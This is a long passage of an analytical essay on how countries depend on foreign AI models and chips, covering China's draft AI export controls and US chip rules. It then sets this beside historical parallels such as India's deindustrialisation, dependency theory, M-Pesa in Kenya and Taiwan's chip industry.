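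Ethiopia had similar trouble as a customer. In 2006, the Chinese company ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in credit for a national phone network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a country can replace a model without replacing physical equipment. It applies better to the cloud services and chips that models run on. Alibaba, for example, gives its Qwen models away partly to attract customers to its cloud.

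### China's draft export controls

Beijing may restrict some of these models. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and the public consultation ended on November 15, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules are not yet final, but exporters already have to register certain transfers.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) explains that the draft requires an export licence for a large model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are over the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under it but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts the published versions of these models because their technology is already public.

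The draft also exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Foreigners could therefore keep using Chinese models this way, though the developer can cut off access at any time. It would be much safer for a ministry in another country to install a model on its own servers, but if the model was unpublished, the ministry might need Beijing's permission. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, though officials could presumably still refuse them.

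In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times gives the official reasoning that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and so wants to protect its core technologies. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and control, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that the most powerful Chinese models won't remain free to download.

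*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in Singapore's The Straits Times, takes a middle position, arguing that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models but is making clear that it can. Hirschman would have recognised that ability as a source of influence. But closing the models would cost Chinese developers revenue, so they have their own reasons to keep publishing. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access tripled after it released Kimi K3.

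### America's control over chips

A government with its own copy of a model still needs chips to run it, and most good ones are American designs. For several years, Chinese companies got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this, according to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

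The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that AI training can take. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

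Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next flagship model is already late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The open models that other countries see as their alternative to American AI therefore still rely partly on American chips and models. If Moonshot slows down, a ministry in Africa that uses its Kimi models will also wait longer for new versions.

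Data-centre owners elsewhere in Asia bear part of the cost of the rule. Some are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reports, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Other things may also have pushed the price down.

The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. American policy has been hard to predict. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the system, and the November rule formally abolished most of it while adding the new restrictions.

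### Gulf states with money but not chips

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford enormous data centres, but the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes them. If the United States stopped granting licences, the chips already installed would keep working. The damage would come over several years, as those chips aged and competitors bought better ones. Replacements would be hard to find because Huawei makes comparatively few AI chips, and buying from Huawei could put future American licences at risk.

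American suppliers would lose something too, because Gulf state funds are large customers of the AI industry and have invested in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Nvidia could probably find other buyers for the chips more easily than Abu Dhabi could replace them. The Gulf states therefore depend more on their chip suppliers than the company in Nairobi does on its model supplier, despite being much richer.

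Some states have already made concessions for access to foreign AI. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. This concession resembles the "I will do what you want" half of Lee's bargain, but Abu Dhabi received technology and investment instead of help feeding the poor. Malaysia got less for its concession. According to Sharma, its government announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

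### The Netherlands and Taiwan

Dutch and Taiwanese companies rent American models like everyone else, but their governments could retaliate if the United States cut them off. Without Taiwan's factories, American companies would soon run short of new AI chips, and without engineers and spare parts from the Dutch company ASML, the machines that make those chips would eventually stop working. Each side could hurt the other badly, so neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is dependent in the sense used here.

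Taiwan and the Netherlands can make only limited use of their power over the chip supply. Taiwan would wreck its own economy by stopping chip exports, and it relies on the United States for weapons. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will make Taiwan easier to replace. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, which lets the United States legally restrict who buys them. The Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling those machines to China since 2019, after American pressure.

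A country's bargaining position therefore depends on its whole relationship with the supplier's government. The World Bank notes that developing countries rely heavily on a few large economies to buy their exports. A government that could replace its American AI within a week might still give in to a tariff threat, as Canada did when it dropped its digital services tax.

In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of countries with useful parts of the supply chain. Members sign a non-binding declaration about securing the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to data centres. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined in early 2026. The World Bank finds that signatories have strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States. But membership doesn't guarantee access, and the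 November rule still added Singapore to the list of countries that need licences.

Several poorer countries have some bargaining power because they produce minerals that chips and data centres need. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, mines most of the world's cobalt. This power is weaker if buyers can stockpile a mineral, find another source or design products that don't need it.

### Backups, national models and shared computing

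The World Bank advises buying from several countries and keeping systems interchangeable, which takes some money and effort. If the company in Nairobi pays $500 a month to keep a second model tested and ready, it spends $6,000 a year to reduce the cost of a cut-off from $120,000 to $4,000. The backup pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is more than about 5% a year. A hospital or a power company should buy one even if a cut-off is much less likely, since it has more to lose.

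Keeping systems interchangeable also has hidden drawbacks. The company has to avoid features that only one supplier offers, even when they would save time, and it may lose a discount for buying everything in one place. The US government is promoting the opposite approach, bundled systems that are convenient to buy but harder to switch away from. Its American AI Exports Program helps American companies sell chips, models and software abroad as a bundle, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

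Many governments are building their own AI instead. Another article from CNAS (2026) attributes much of this to fear that Washington will change its rules or use other countries' reliance against them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and developers have disclosed how they made 40 of those. Of these 40, 17 were built from scratch, 19 were adapted from existing open-weight models, and four involved both approaches.

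More than half of these 40 projects therefore need somebody else's open model. Building a model from scratch costs far more. A country that does so no longer depends on Moonshot continuing to publish its models, but its own model will also become outdated unless it pays for a successor, and it will probably train both on imported chips. Drawing on models from more than one country is a cheaper form of protection. According to Sharma, Southeast Asia's leading models are built on a mixture of American and Chinese ones.

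The strongest objection to relying on open models is that developers may stop releasing them. The World Bank describes today's favourable conditions as "a closing window", because the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

A government can limit the damage by keeping copies of the best models now. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is more expensive. The model would fill most of the memory of an eight-chip B300 server, which costs roughly half a million dollars. A ministry could afford one or two, but serving a whole country would take many more.

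Small countries can share the cost of computing. The European Union plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, at a cost of about €30 billion. That is around 4% of what companies are investing in American data centres this year, and the centres will probably use mostly American chips. They would still make Europe safer from a sudden cut-off, because an American company can suspend a cloud account overnight, while chips installed in these centres would run for years, giving Europe time to find replacements.

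Buying from both the United States and China protects a country best while the two compete for customers. If a Brazilian ministry runs Kimi on Nvidia chips, Beijing could deny it the next model or Washington could deny it the next chips, but each government would have a reason to win over a customer that the other had abandoned. The protection would fail if both came to see their strongest models as too dangerous to export. Both already worry about AI that can carry out cyberattacks, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks of advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. If they decided to keep such models at home, a country that had bought from both would be left with the same older models as other importing countries.

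## Industrialisation, colonial trade and dependency theory

People who warn that AI could divide the world often point to the nineteenth century, when Britain and a few other countries industrialised and left most of the world far behind. Many of the countries that fell behind were colonies, so they may have done so because they lacked the newest machines or because they were under foreign rule. The difference matters for AI because no AI-rich state governs Kenya or the Philippines.

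### The Great Divergence

Historians call this split the Great Divergence, the title of a 2000 book by Kenneth Pomeranz. According to the World Bank, Britain was roughly four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century.

The gap had begun to open well before industrialisation, so steam engines can't explain all of it. Stephen Broadberry, Johann Custodis and Bishnupriya Gupta estimate in *India and the great divergence* (2015) that Indian income per person was over 60% of the British level in 1600 and less than 15% in 1871. A figure of 60% would make Britain about 1.7 times as rich as India in 1600. Combined with the World Bank's figures, this implies that Britain's lead grew about 2.4-fold before industrialisation and 2.5-fold in the two centuries after it began.

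UNDP describes the world of 1800 as having "almost no income gap" between regions. This seems too strong, even though average incomes would differ less between regions than between Britain and India. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that western Europe was already about twice as rich as Asia in 1820.

Pomeranz compared England with the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, and argued that living standards in the two were similar until the late eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its workshops and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of the cotton and sugar. Pomeranz calculated that in 1830 Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of sheep pasture to replace its American cotton with wool, which is more than all of its farmland.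 On this account, England's industrial growth depended on conquest as well as technology, because its spinning machines needed raw cotton from the Americas.

In *Essays in the Economic History of India*, Nagar (2024) objects that the comparison with China is unfair because English farm labourers lived on wages alone, while tenants in the Yangzi Delta also had hereditary rights to their land.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, puts more weight on prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that replaced workers with coal could pay for itself in Britain but not in India. Joel Mokyr emphasises the exchange of useful knowledge between scientists and craftsmen. Tirthankar Roy, in *Useful & Reliable*, rejects that explanation for colonial India, where contact with Europeans brought in new techniques but left large areas untouched.

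Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson blame institutions, arguing that European colonisers often set up governments designed to extract wealth, which discouraged investment. Nagar thinks this theory fits India poorly. Colonial India had secure property, low taxes on business and free trade, and followed nine of ten market-friendly policies that economists widely recommended in the 1990s, yet incomes stagnated. The tenth was public spending on health and education, but Nagar doubts its absence was decisive. However, UNDP treats skills as the first priority for AI, so this spending may now be the most important of the ten policies.

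### How India lost its place in world manufacturing

In the early eighteenth century, India was a leading exporter of cotton cloth. The table gives Paul Bairoch's estimates, published in 1982, of India's and Britain's shares of world manufacturing. The figures for India include present-day Pakistan and Bangladesh.

| Year | India | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| 1800 | 19.7% | 4.3% |
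| 1830 | 17.6% | 9.5% |
| 1860 | 8.6% | 19.9% |
| 1880 | 2.8% | 22.9% |
| 1900 | 1.7% | 18.5% |

India's share of world manufacturing fell at first mostly because output grew elsewhere. By Bairoch's index, India made about as much in 1830 as in 1750, while British output grew greatly. Indian output then fell by about 70% over the next 50 years.

That fall is probably exaggerated. In *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, Roy (2011) used records of cotton growing and trade to estimate Indian cloth production. It fell by only a quarter between 1820 and 1880, and by 1900 it was above its 1820 level. Cotton was India's most important manufacturing industry, so total manufacturing output is unlikely to have fallen so much further.

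Machines gave factories an enormous advantage in spinning. Nagar's estimates imply that an Indian hand spinner made about 37 pounds of yarn a year, while a worker in an Indian mill in 1900 made about 4,300. In Britain, where the machines came first, a pound of medium-fine yarn cost 16 shillings in 1779 and little more than one in 1830. As early as 1793, the directors of the East India Company, which brought Indian cloth to Britain, complained that British muslins looked as good as Indian ones and cost at least a quarter less. (They were arguing against a new ban on Indian cloth, so they had a reason to play down how well it sold.)

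British cloth later took over much of India's own market. *Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson, 2008) reports that India was still a net exporter of textiles in 1800, and that imports supplied 5% of its market in 1833 and around 60% in 1877.

### Causes within India

Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, argue that problems within India contributed more to its industrial decline until about 1810, and that competition from British machine production contributed more from then until 1860.

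The earlier problems began with food. The Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century, and war, higher rents and more frequent drought reduced harvests. Grain became more expensive, and because workers spent most of their pay on it, their wages had to rise too. But the world market set the price of cloth, so merchants could not raise it to cover the higher wages. Suppose a piece of cloth sold for 10 rupees, of which 6 went on wages. If wages rose by 25%, the merchant would pay 7.5 rupees in wages and have 2.5 left instead of 4 for cotton, transport and profit.

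Williamson's best evidence that British competition was not the only cause of India's industrial decline comes from the terms of trade. If it had been the only cause, India's imports should have become much cheaper relative to its exports. Between 1800 and 1870, the terms of trade improved by 247% in Latin America and 270% in the Middle East, but by only 15% in India, which lost at least as much of its industry.

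The evidence on timing is less convincing. Williamson cites Bairoch's figures to show that India was already losing ground before 1800, but those figures imply that its output fell by only about 7% between 1750 and 1800. Broadberry and colleagues find a small fall in industrial output in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Roy and Nagar place the main decline in hand spinning after 1860, when railways carried machine-made goods inland.

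Conquest also cost India money directly. From 1765, the East India Company collected taxes in Bengal and spent part of them on the goods it exported, so Indians paid for their own exports. Maddison put later transfers to Britain at about 1% of Indian income a year. If India had invested all of that at a 10% return, its economy would have grown about 0.1 percentage points a year faster. This loss was serious but far too small to explain a tenfold gap.

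### Tariffs set in London

Britain protected its own cotton industry before it opened India's market. Between 1701 and 1722, Parliament shut most Indian cotton cloth out of Britain. It later replaced the bans with high duties. In 1824, the duty on Indian calico entering Britain was 67.5%, while the duty on British cloth entering India was 2.5%. Britain's barriers hurt the Indian districts that wove for export, but exports were a small part of the industry. Roy estimates that exports were 1–2% of production in 1795, while Williamson's figure for 1800 is equivalent to 6–7% of the home market.

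India's colonial government at first used import duties mainly to raise money. In 1860, it raised the duty on yarn to 5% and doubled the rates on other goods, according to *Trade Policy, 1800–1947*. Cotton manufacturers in Lancashire objected that the duties protected Indian mills. The House of Commons condemned the duties in July 1877, and by 1882 the government of India had abolished nearly all of them.

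India's colonial government was short of money and brought back duties on imported cotton in 1894, but it also began to tax Indian mill cloth that competed with British cloth. Lancashire still objected. One of its MPs, Sir Henry James, told the Commons that the county had always considered the import duty "a dead weight upon its trade", according to the UK Parliament's record of the debate. From 1896, imported cloth and Indian mill cloth were both taxed at 3.5%, which left Indian mills with no protection.

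The Ottoman Empire was never a British colony, but imports' share of its textile market rose by about 73 percentage points during the nineteenth century, compared with 68 in India and only 15 in Mexico, according to Williamson. The Ottomans had agreed to low tariffs in an 1838 treaty with Britain, while independent Mexico protected its mills. Control over tariffs may therefore have mattered more than formal independence. Another explanation, from Williamson, is that Mexico's export prices rose less, so fewer workers left manufacturing for mines and farms.

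India gained control of its tariffs in the 1920s, while still a colony, and used them to protect its mills. Between 1920 and 1940, net imports of cloth fell by almost three-quarters and the mills' output rose two and a half times. The Depression and Gandhi's boycott of foreign cloth also helped.

No foreign parliament sets Kenya's tariffs today. The nearest modern equivalent to that control is the pressure that made Canada drop its digital services tax. Such pressure works only while the weaker country has more to lose from a trade war.

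### Whether machines or trade took the jobs

A tariff could have protected Indian mills from Lancashire competition, but hand spinners would still have lost work to those mills. Nagar estimates that the number of hand spinners fell from about 4.5 million in 1860 to 0.8 million in 1900, while India's total yarn output more than tripled.

Nagar uses a model to separate the effects of machines and trade. It compares what happened with two scenarios without foreign trade, one in which India has only hand tools and another in which Indian factories can adopt modern machines. Nagar concludes that technology was the main cause of the job losses. The separation is partly artificial, because India imported nearly all of its textile machinery and could not have had the machines without trade.

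Britain lost more textile jobs than India relative to its population. Nagar cites estimates that half a million hand spinners and a quarter of a million cotton weavers lost their work in Britain, or about 3% of the population. In India, the losses between 1860 and 1900 were less than 2%. Yet Britain grew rich, so job losses alone cannot explain why the two economies diverged. Britain created many new industries, while India created few. The creation of new jobs seems to have mattered more than the number lost to machines, which supports Lee's emphasis on whether AI will create equivalent jobs.

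### Cheap cloth and surviving handlooms

Indians who bought cloth gained from the new machines. Roy estimates that cloth consumption per person rose from 5.1 square yards a year in 1820 to 10.9 in 1900 and 15.2 in 1940. Much of the imported cloth therefore added to what people already wore. The 1820 figure is the least certain, because Roy had to infer the size of that year's cotton crop. Cloth had become so cheap that people could buy more of it without being much richer overall.

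Hand weaving also survived on a large scale, as Roy argues in *The Crafts and Capitalism*. Factory yarn lowered the weavers' costs, and power looms were poorly suited to the complicated patterns many women wanted in their saris. By 1940, hand weavers made nearly twice as much cloth as in 1820.

After 1900, many handloom weavers adopted the flying shuttle, a device that sped up their looms. By 1940, each weaver was making about 2.3 times as much cloth, but total sales of handwoven cloth had grown only 1.7-fold, so about a quarter of the jobs had gone. The shuttle helped individual weavers but reduced their number, even though imports were falling.

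### AI as a second Great Divergence

UNDP, the World Bank and the Council of Economic Advisers all compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. UNDP attributes the first divergence to steam engines and mechanised production, without mentioning colonies. The Council cites Pomeranz when it introduces the comparison, but leaves out the colonial half of his thesis. Both accounts therefore make the first divergence look more purely technological than it was.

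The World Bank's Indermit Gill writes that today's developing economies "missed the first Industrial Revolution" and suffered for it for two centuries. India is a strange example, because it had railways and cotton mills by the 1850s and one of the world's largest factory textile industries by the early twentieth century. Its problem was that most people farmed, and farm productivity barely rose until new seeds and fertilisers arrived around 1970. If 70% of an economy doesn't grow and the other 30% grows by 2% a year, the whole economy grows by only 0.6%.

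Indian history therefore gives more support to another part of the World Bank's advice, which is to spread simple AI tools widely instead of concentrating on a few advanced projects. According to the Bank, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. Similar savings across much of the countryside would help more people than the cotton mills could.

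AI is also arriving in poor countries much faster than steam power did. In six developing economies that the World Bank surveyed, one in five small firms uses AI chatbots, only slightly below the American share. Low wages discouraged Indian firms from buying British machines, by Allen's reasoning, but they are less of an obstacle to using a chatbot.

The starting point is different too, since many poorer countries have recently been catching up. Since 2000, India has narrowed its gap with Britain, which Gill calls impossible to bridge, to less than six to one after adjusting for prices. But the gaps between countries are now far larger than in 1800. UNDP points out that Singapore is nearly 200 times as rich per person as Afghanistan, and a country that starts so far behind has less money for the electricity and schooling that AI requires.

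### The Prebisch–Singer thesis

Worries about trade between rich and poor countries continued after political independence. In 1950, Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer, economists at the United Nations, separately argued that exporters of raw materials face worsening terms of trade. British trade figures suggested that a given amount of raw materials bought about a third fewer manufactured goods in the 1940s than in the 1870s.

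They gave two reasons. First, as people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials. Second, productivity gains raise wages and profits in rich countries but lower prices in poor ones. Suppose coffee growers and tractor makers both double what they produce per hour. In the tractor factory, unions and owners take the gain as higher wages and profits, so tractors cost the same as before. Coffee growers compete with each other and with unemployed people who would work for very little, so the price of coffee halves. The growers produce twice as much coffee but can buy no more tractors than before.

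In this account, market power and surplus labour cause the harm, and would do so even without conquest or colonial tariffs, so it could happen just as easily today.

The original evidence was weak. British import prices included the cost of shipping, which had fallen, so coffee could become cheaper in London without the grower being paid less. Manufactured goods had also improved, so a tractor that cost twice as much might do three times the work.

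Later studies partly support the thesis. Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang (1988) found that commodity prices fell by about 0.6% a year relative to manufactures between 1900 and 1986. At that rate, a sack of coffee would buy 45% fewer manufactured goods after a century. John Cuddington, Rodney Ludema and Shamila Jayasuriya later argued that most of the fall came in a single drop around 1921, with no steady trend before or after. In the longest study, David Harvey and colleagues (2010) followed 25 commodities, some back to 1650. Eleven had become cheaper over the long run, and none had a lasting upward trend.

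For much of the nineteenth century, the terms of trade of most poor regions improved enormously. Williamson thinks this also did damage, because high prices for sugar or cotton drew workers out of manufacturing. These regions' terms of trade improved again in the 2000s, as China bought huge quantities of raw materials and sold cheap manufactured goods.

The modern version of the thesis concerns goods that many poor countries can make more than it concerns raw materials. Prabirjit Sarkar and Singer (1991) found that poor countries' manufactured exports also lost value relative to those of rich countries in the 1970s and 1980s. The IMF model in which robots lower the price of shirts follows similar reasoning, though the thesis includes no prediction about which products AI will make cheaper.

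### Dependency theory

In the 1960s, a group of mostly Latin American scholars argued that poor countries' links with rich ones were a cause of their poverty. In *The Structure of Dependence* (1970), the Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos gave the best-known definition of a dependent country, as one whose economy is "conditioned by the development and expansion of another economy". The dominant country can sustain its own growth, while the dependent one grows mainly in response to it.

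Dos Santos's definition of dependence is much broader than the one used here, under which a country is dependent only if it could not quickly replace its supplier. By his definition, Canada might be dependent because its factories do well when American customers are spending.

Dos Santos distinguished colonial dependence, in which the foreign power controls land, mines and trade, from a newer kind based on technology. After the Second World War, Latin American countries built their own factories but had to buy patented machines from multinational companies. They paid in foreign currency, which they still earned by exporting coffee or copper. This newer kind is the closer precedent for AI because it does not require conquest. One important difference is that some AI models from the previous year can be downloaded for free, whereas a factory owner in 1970 could not get a machine that way.

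Andre Gunder Frank took the strongest position. In *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966), he argued that rich countries had made poor ones poor by draining their wealth from village to provincial city to capital, and finally to Europe or the United States. His main evidence was that Latin American industry grew fastest during the two world wars and the Depression, when trade and investment links were weakest. On this view, poor countries should break away from the world capitalist economy.

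Wars protected local factories from foreign competition, which supports the case for temporary tariffs but gives little evidence about whether a country would do well cut off for decades. Burma tried to isolate itself after 1962 and became one of the poorest countries in Asia. Canada and Australia grew rich while exporting raw materials and relying heavily on foreign investment.

In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, and the Chilean Enzo Faletto argued that dependent countries can still grow. They thought the outcome depends on politics inside each country, especially on how local business owners, workers and the state deal with foreign companies. Brazil seemed to support their argument. Its economy grew by about 10% a year between 1968 and 1973, with foreign companies making most of its cars,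 while the gap between rich and poor widened. This suggests that a country's gains from foreign AI models could go mostly to people who were already well off.

The economist Sanjaya Lall asked in 1975 whether dependence was a useful concept, pointing out that foreign investors played a larger role in Canada and Belgium than in India or Pakistan. If rich countries also have these features of dependence, the features can't be what makes other countries poor.

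East Asia is the standard counterexample to dependency theory. South Korea and Taiwan had been Japanese colonies, relied on the United States for protection and export markets, and bought much of their technology from Japan. They still became rich, contrary to Frank's theory. Defenders of dependency theory reply that both had unusual advantages, including generous American aid during the Cold War and governments strong enough to set terms for foreign companies. This reply is a better defence of Cardoso and Faletto's version than of Frank's, because it implies that a country can start out dependent and still catch up.

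## Catching up with borrowed technology

Few poor countries have caught up with rich ones as South Korea and Taiwan did. Of 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960, only 13 had become high-income by 2008, according to a 2012 World Bank study.

### Adoption lags and intensity of use

The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's first use and its arrival in a given country. The World Bank estimates that lower-income countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich countries did. The lag fell to about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT spread much faster. At launch, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

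A long lag leaves a country much poorer than the leading countries when they keep growing. Suppose that output per person in a leading country grows by 1.5% a year, and that another country follows the same path some years later.

| Lag | How many times richer the leading country is |
|---|---|
| 80 years (steam) | 3.3 |
| 40 years (electricity) | 1.8 |
| 20 years (computers and the internet) | 1.3 |

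Comin and Mestieri (2018) find in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that adoption lags in rich and poor countries became more alike over two centuries. That alone would have narrowed the income gap, but the countries diverged in intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses a technology once it has it. Lags account for much of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity accounts for the divergence in the twentieth.

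For example, suppose a technology makes each worker who uses it 50% more productive. If 80% of workers use it in a rich country and 20% in a poor one, output rises by 40% in the first and 10% in the second, so the ratio of the rich country's output to the poor one's rises by 27%. After five such technologies, that ratio is 3.3 times what it was at the start, even if each technology reached both countries on the same day.

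In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that the two patterns together explain 80% of the divergence since 1820. In their model, technology determines income. The true share could be lower because income also affects which technology people use. A farmer may have no tractor, for example, because she can't afford one.

This history casts doubt on the OECD and Harvard forecast's assumption that late adopters of AI will eventually use it as much as the leaders. In the twentieth century, poor countries often didn't use new technologies as much as rich countries did, even after adopting them. The large gap in how many people use ChatGPT is therefore a stronger reason for concern than its quick arrival is for reassurance.

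### Computers in the United States and Europe

Even rich countries can gain very different amounts from the same technology. Between 1973 and 1995, output per hour of work grew by 1.2% a year in the United States and 2.4% in the 15 countries that made up the European Union before 2004. Between 1995 and 2006, as computers and the internet spread, the American rate rose to 2.3% while the European rate fell to 1.5%, according to the economists Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer. Over those 11 years, American output per hour rose about 9% relative to Europe's. The OECD and Harvard model projects a gap of roughly that size after ten years between the countries that gain most and least from AI.

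Some of the American gain came from making computers and chips, which supports Lee's emphasis on owning the technology. But much of it came from shops, wholesalers and banks, whose European competitors could buy the same machines. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared companies operating in Britain. American-owned companies got more out of their computers than other foreign-owned ones, and British workplaces also got more out of their computers after American companies took them over. The researchers attributed this to management practices, such as promoting good workers and dealing with bad ones more quickly.

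Similarly, factories had to redesign their layouts before they got the full benefit of electricity, according to the World Bank. A country doesn't need a frontier model to reorganise its offices, but doing so usually takes longer than buying an AI subscription.

### Mobile money in Kenya

M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people store money on a phone account and send it by text message, is the best-known case of a poor country gaining from technology it didn't produce. The British company Vodafone developed it with £1 million from the UK's aid department, and its Kenyan affiliate, Safaricom, launched it in March 2007. Within ten years, at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households was using it.

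Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), estimated its effect on poverty. They first surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned several times until 2014. People who choose to use M-Pesa may differ from people who don't, so Suri and Jack compared households by how many M-Pesa agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. (Agents are the local businesses that take deposits and pay out cash.)

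By 2014, households with more new M-Pesa agents nearby were spending more and were less likely to be extremely poor. The effect was largest in households headed by women, where having six new agents nearby instead of none was associated with 18.5% higher consumption per person. Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the Kenyan total, out of extreme poverty.

One likely reason is that relatives could send help quickly. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion* reports earlier research on M-Pesa, which found that after a shock to their income, households that didn't use the service cut their consumption by 7%, while users didn't cut theirs. A replication, *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019), found that these results held up.

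The poverty estimate is more controversial. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, object that the study has no control group and that agents may have opened in richer places. These objections seem too strong. The study used households with few new agents nearby as the comparison, and Suri and Jack found that the growth in agents up to 2010 was unrelated to households' earlier consumption.

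Bateman and colleagues have a better point about displacement. Many of the gains came from women who left farming to run small businesses, such as market stalls. If a new stall takes customers from an older one nearby, the study counts the new owner's gain but may miss the neighbour's loss. Applying the result to the whole country would then exaggerate the fall in poverty. The study's researchers also lost touch with 35% of the households outside Nairobi, though the main results changed little when they looked only at villages where fewer had dropped out. M-Pesa probably helped many poor Kenyans through emergencies, but the figure of 194,000 is much less certain.

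Bateman and colleagues also complain that much of M-Pesa's profit goes abroad. When they wrote, Vodafone owned 40% of Safaricom, but Kenya's government owned 35%. The government's share of the $620 million profit in 2019 was about $217 million, and it could also tax Safaricom, which is a Kenyan company. A foreign AI company would pay the government no dividend and probably much less tax.

### How Taiwan learned to make chips

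Taiwan went further than Kenya and moved from using foreign technology to making it. In the early 1970s, its chip industry was mostly low-wage assembly, much of it for foreign companies. Y. S. Sun, the economy minister, wanted Taiwan to make chips itself, and in 1973 he founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory whose main job was to acquire foreign technology, adapt it and pass it on to local companies. Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA, helped draw up the plan, which had a budget of about $10 million over four years.

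Taiwan approached 14 American companies and chose RCA, which offered the best terms and charged $3.5 million for the licence, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. RCA's process was old and made circuits with features 7.5 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), while the leading American factories had reached 3 microns, according to Business Next. But the process was reliable, and chips for products such as watches didn't need anything better.

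The contract covered every stage from design to testing, as well as production management (ISDP, 2025). The first 19 engineers left for RCA in April 1976, and 30 to 40 went in all. One of them, Robert Tsao, spent two months learning how RCA planned its production. He told the Computer History Museum (2012) that he took a complete set of RCA's rules home, where other chip companies later used them.

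ITRI then built a demonstration factory to make chips for sale. Critics thought the government should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to companies, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). But Taiwan had no chip companies yet. ITRI spun off the first, UMC, in 1980, and Tsao later ran it.

TSMC followed in 1987. ITRI's president, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at the American chip company Texas Instruments and doubted that Taiwan could design advanced chips that would sell worldwide, so he proposed a company that would only manufacture other companies' designs. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of the money, the Dutch company Philips supplied capital and newer technology, and ITRI provided the workforce, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. Companies without factories,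 such as Nvidia, could then design chips and have TSMC make them. Taiwan, which had started by buying a second-rate process, became an indispensable supplier because it served chip designers instead of competing with them.

The same officials and advisers also made mistakes. In 1982, Taiwan gave priority to biotechnology on the advice of a similar panel of experts. In *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013), the National Research Council doubted that the modest results had justified the investment.

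### South Korea's bet on memory

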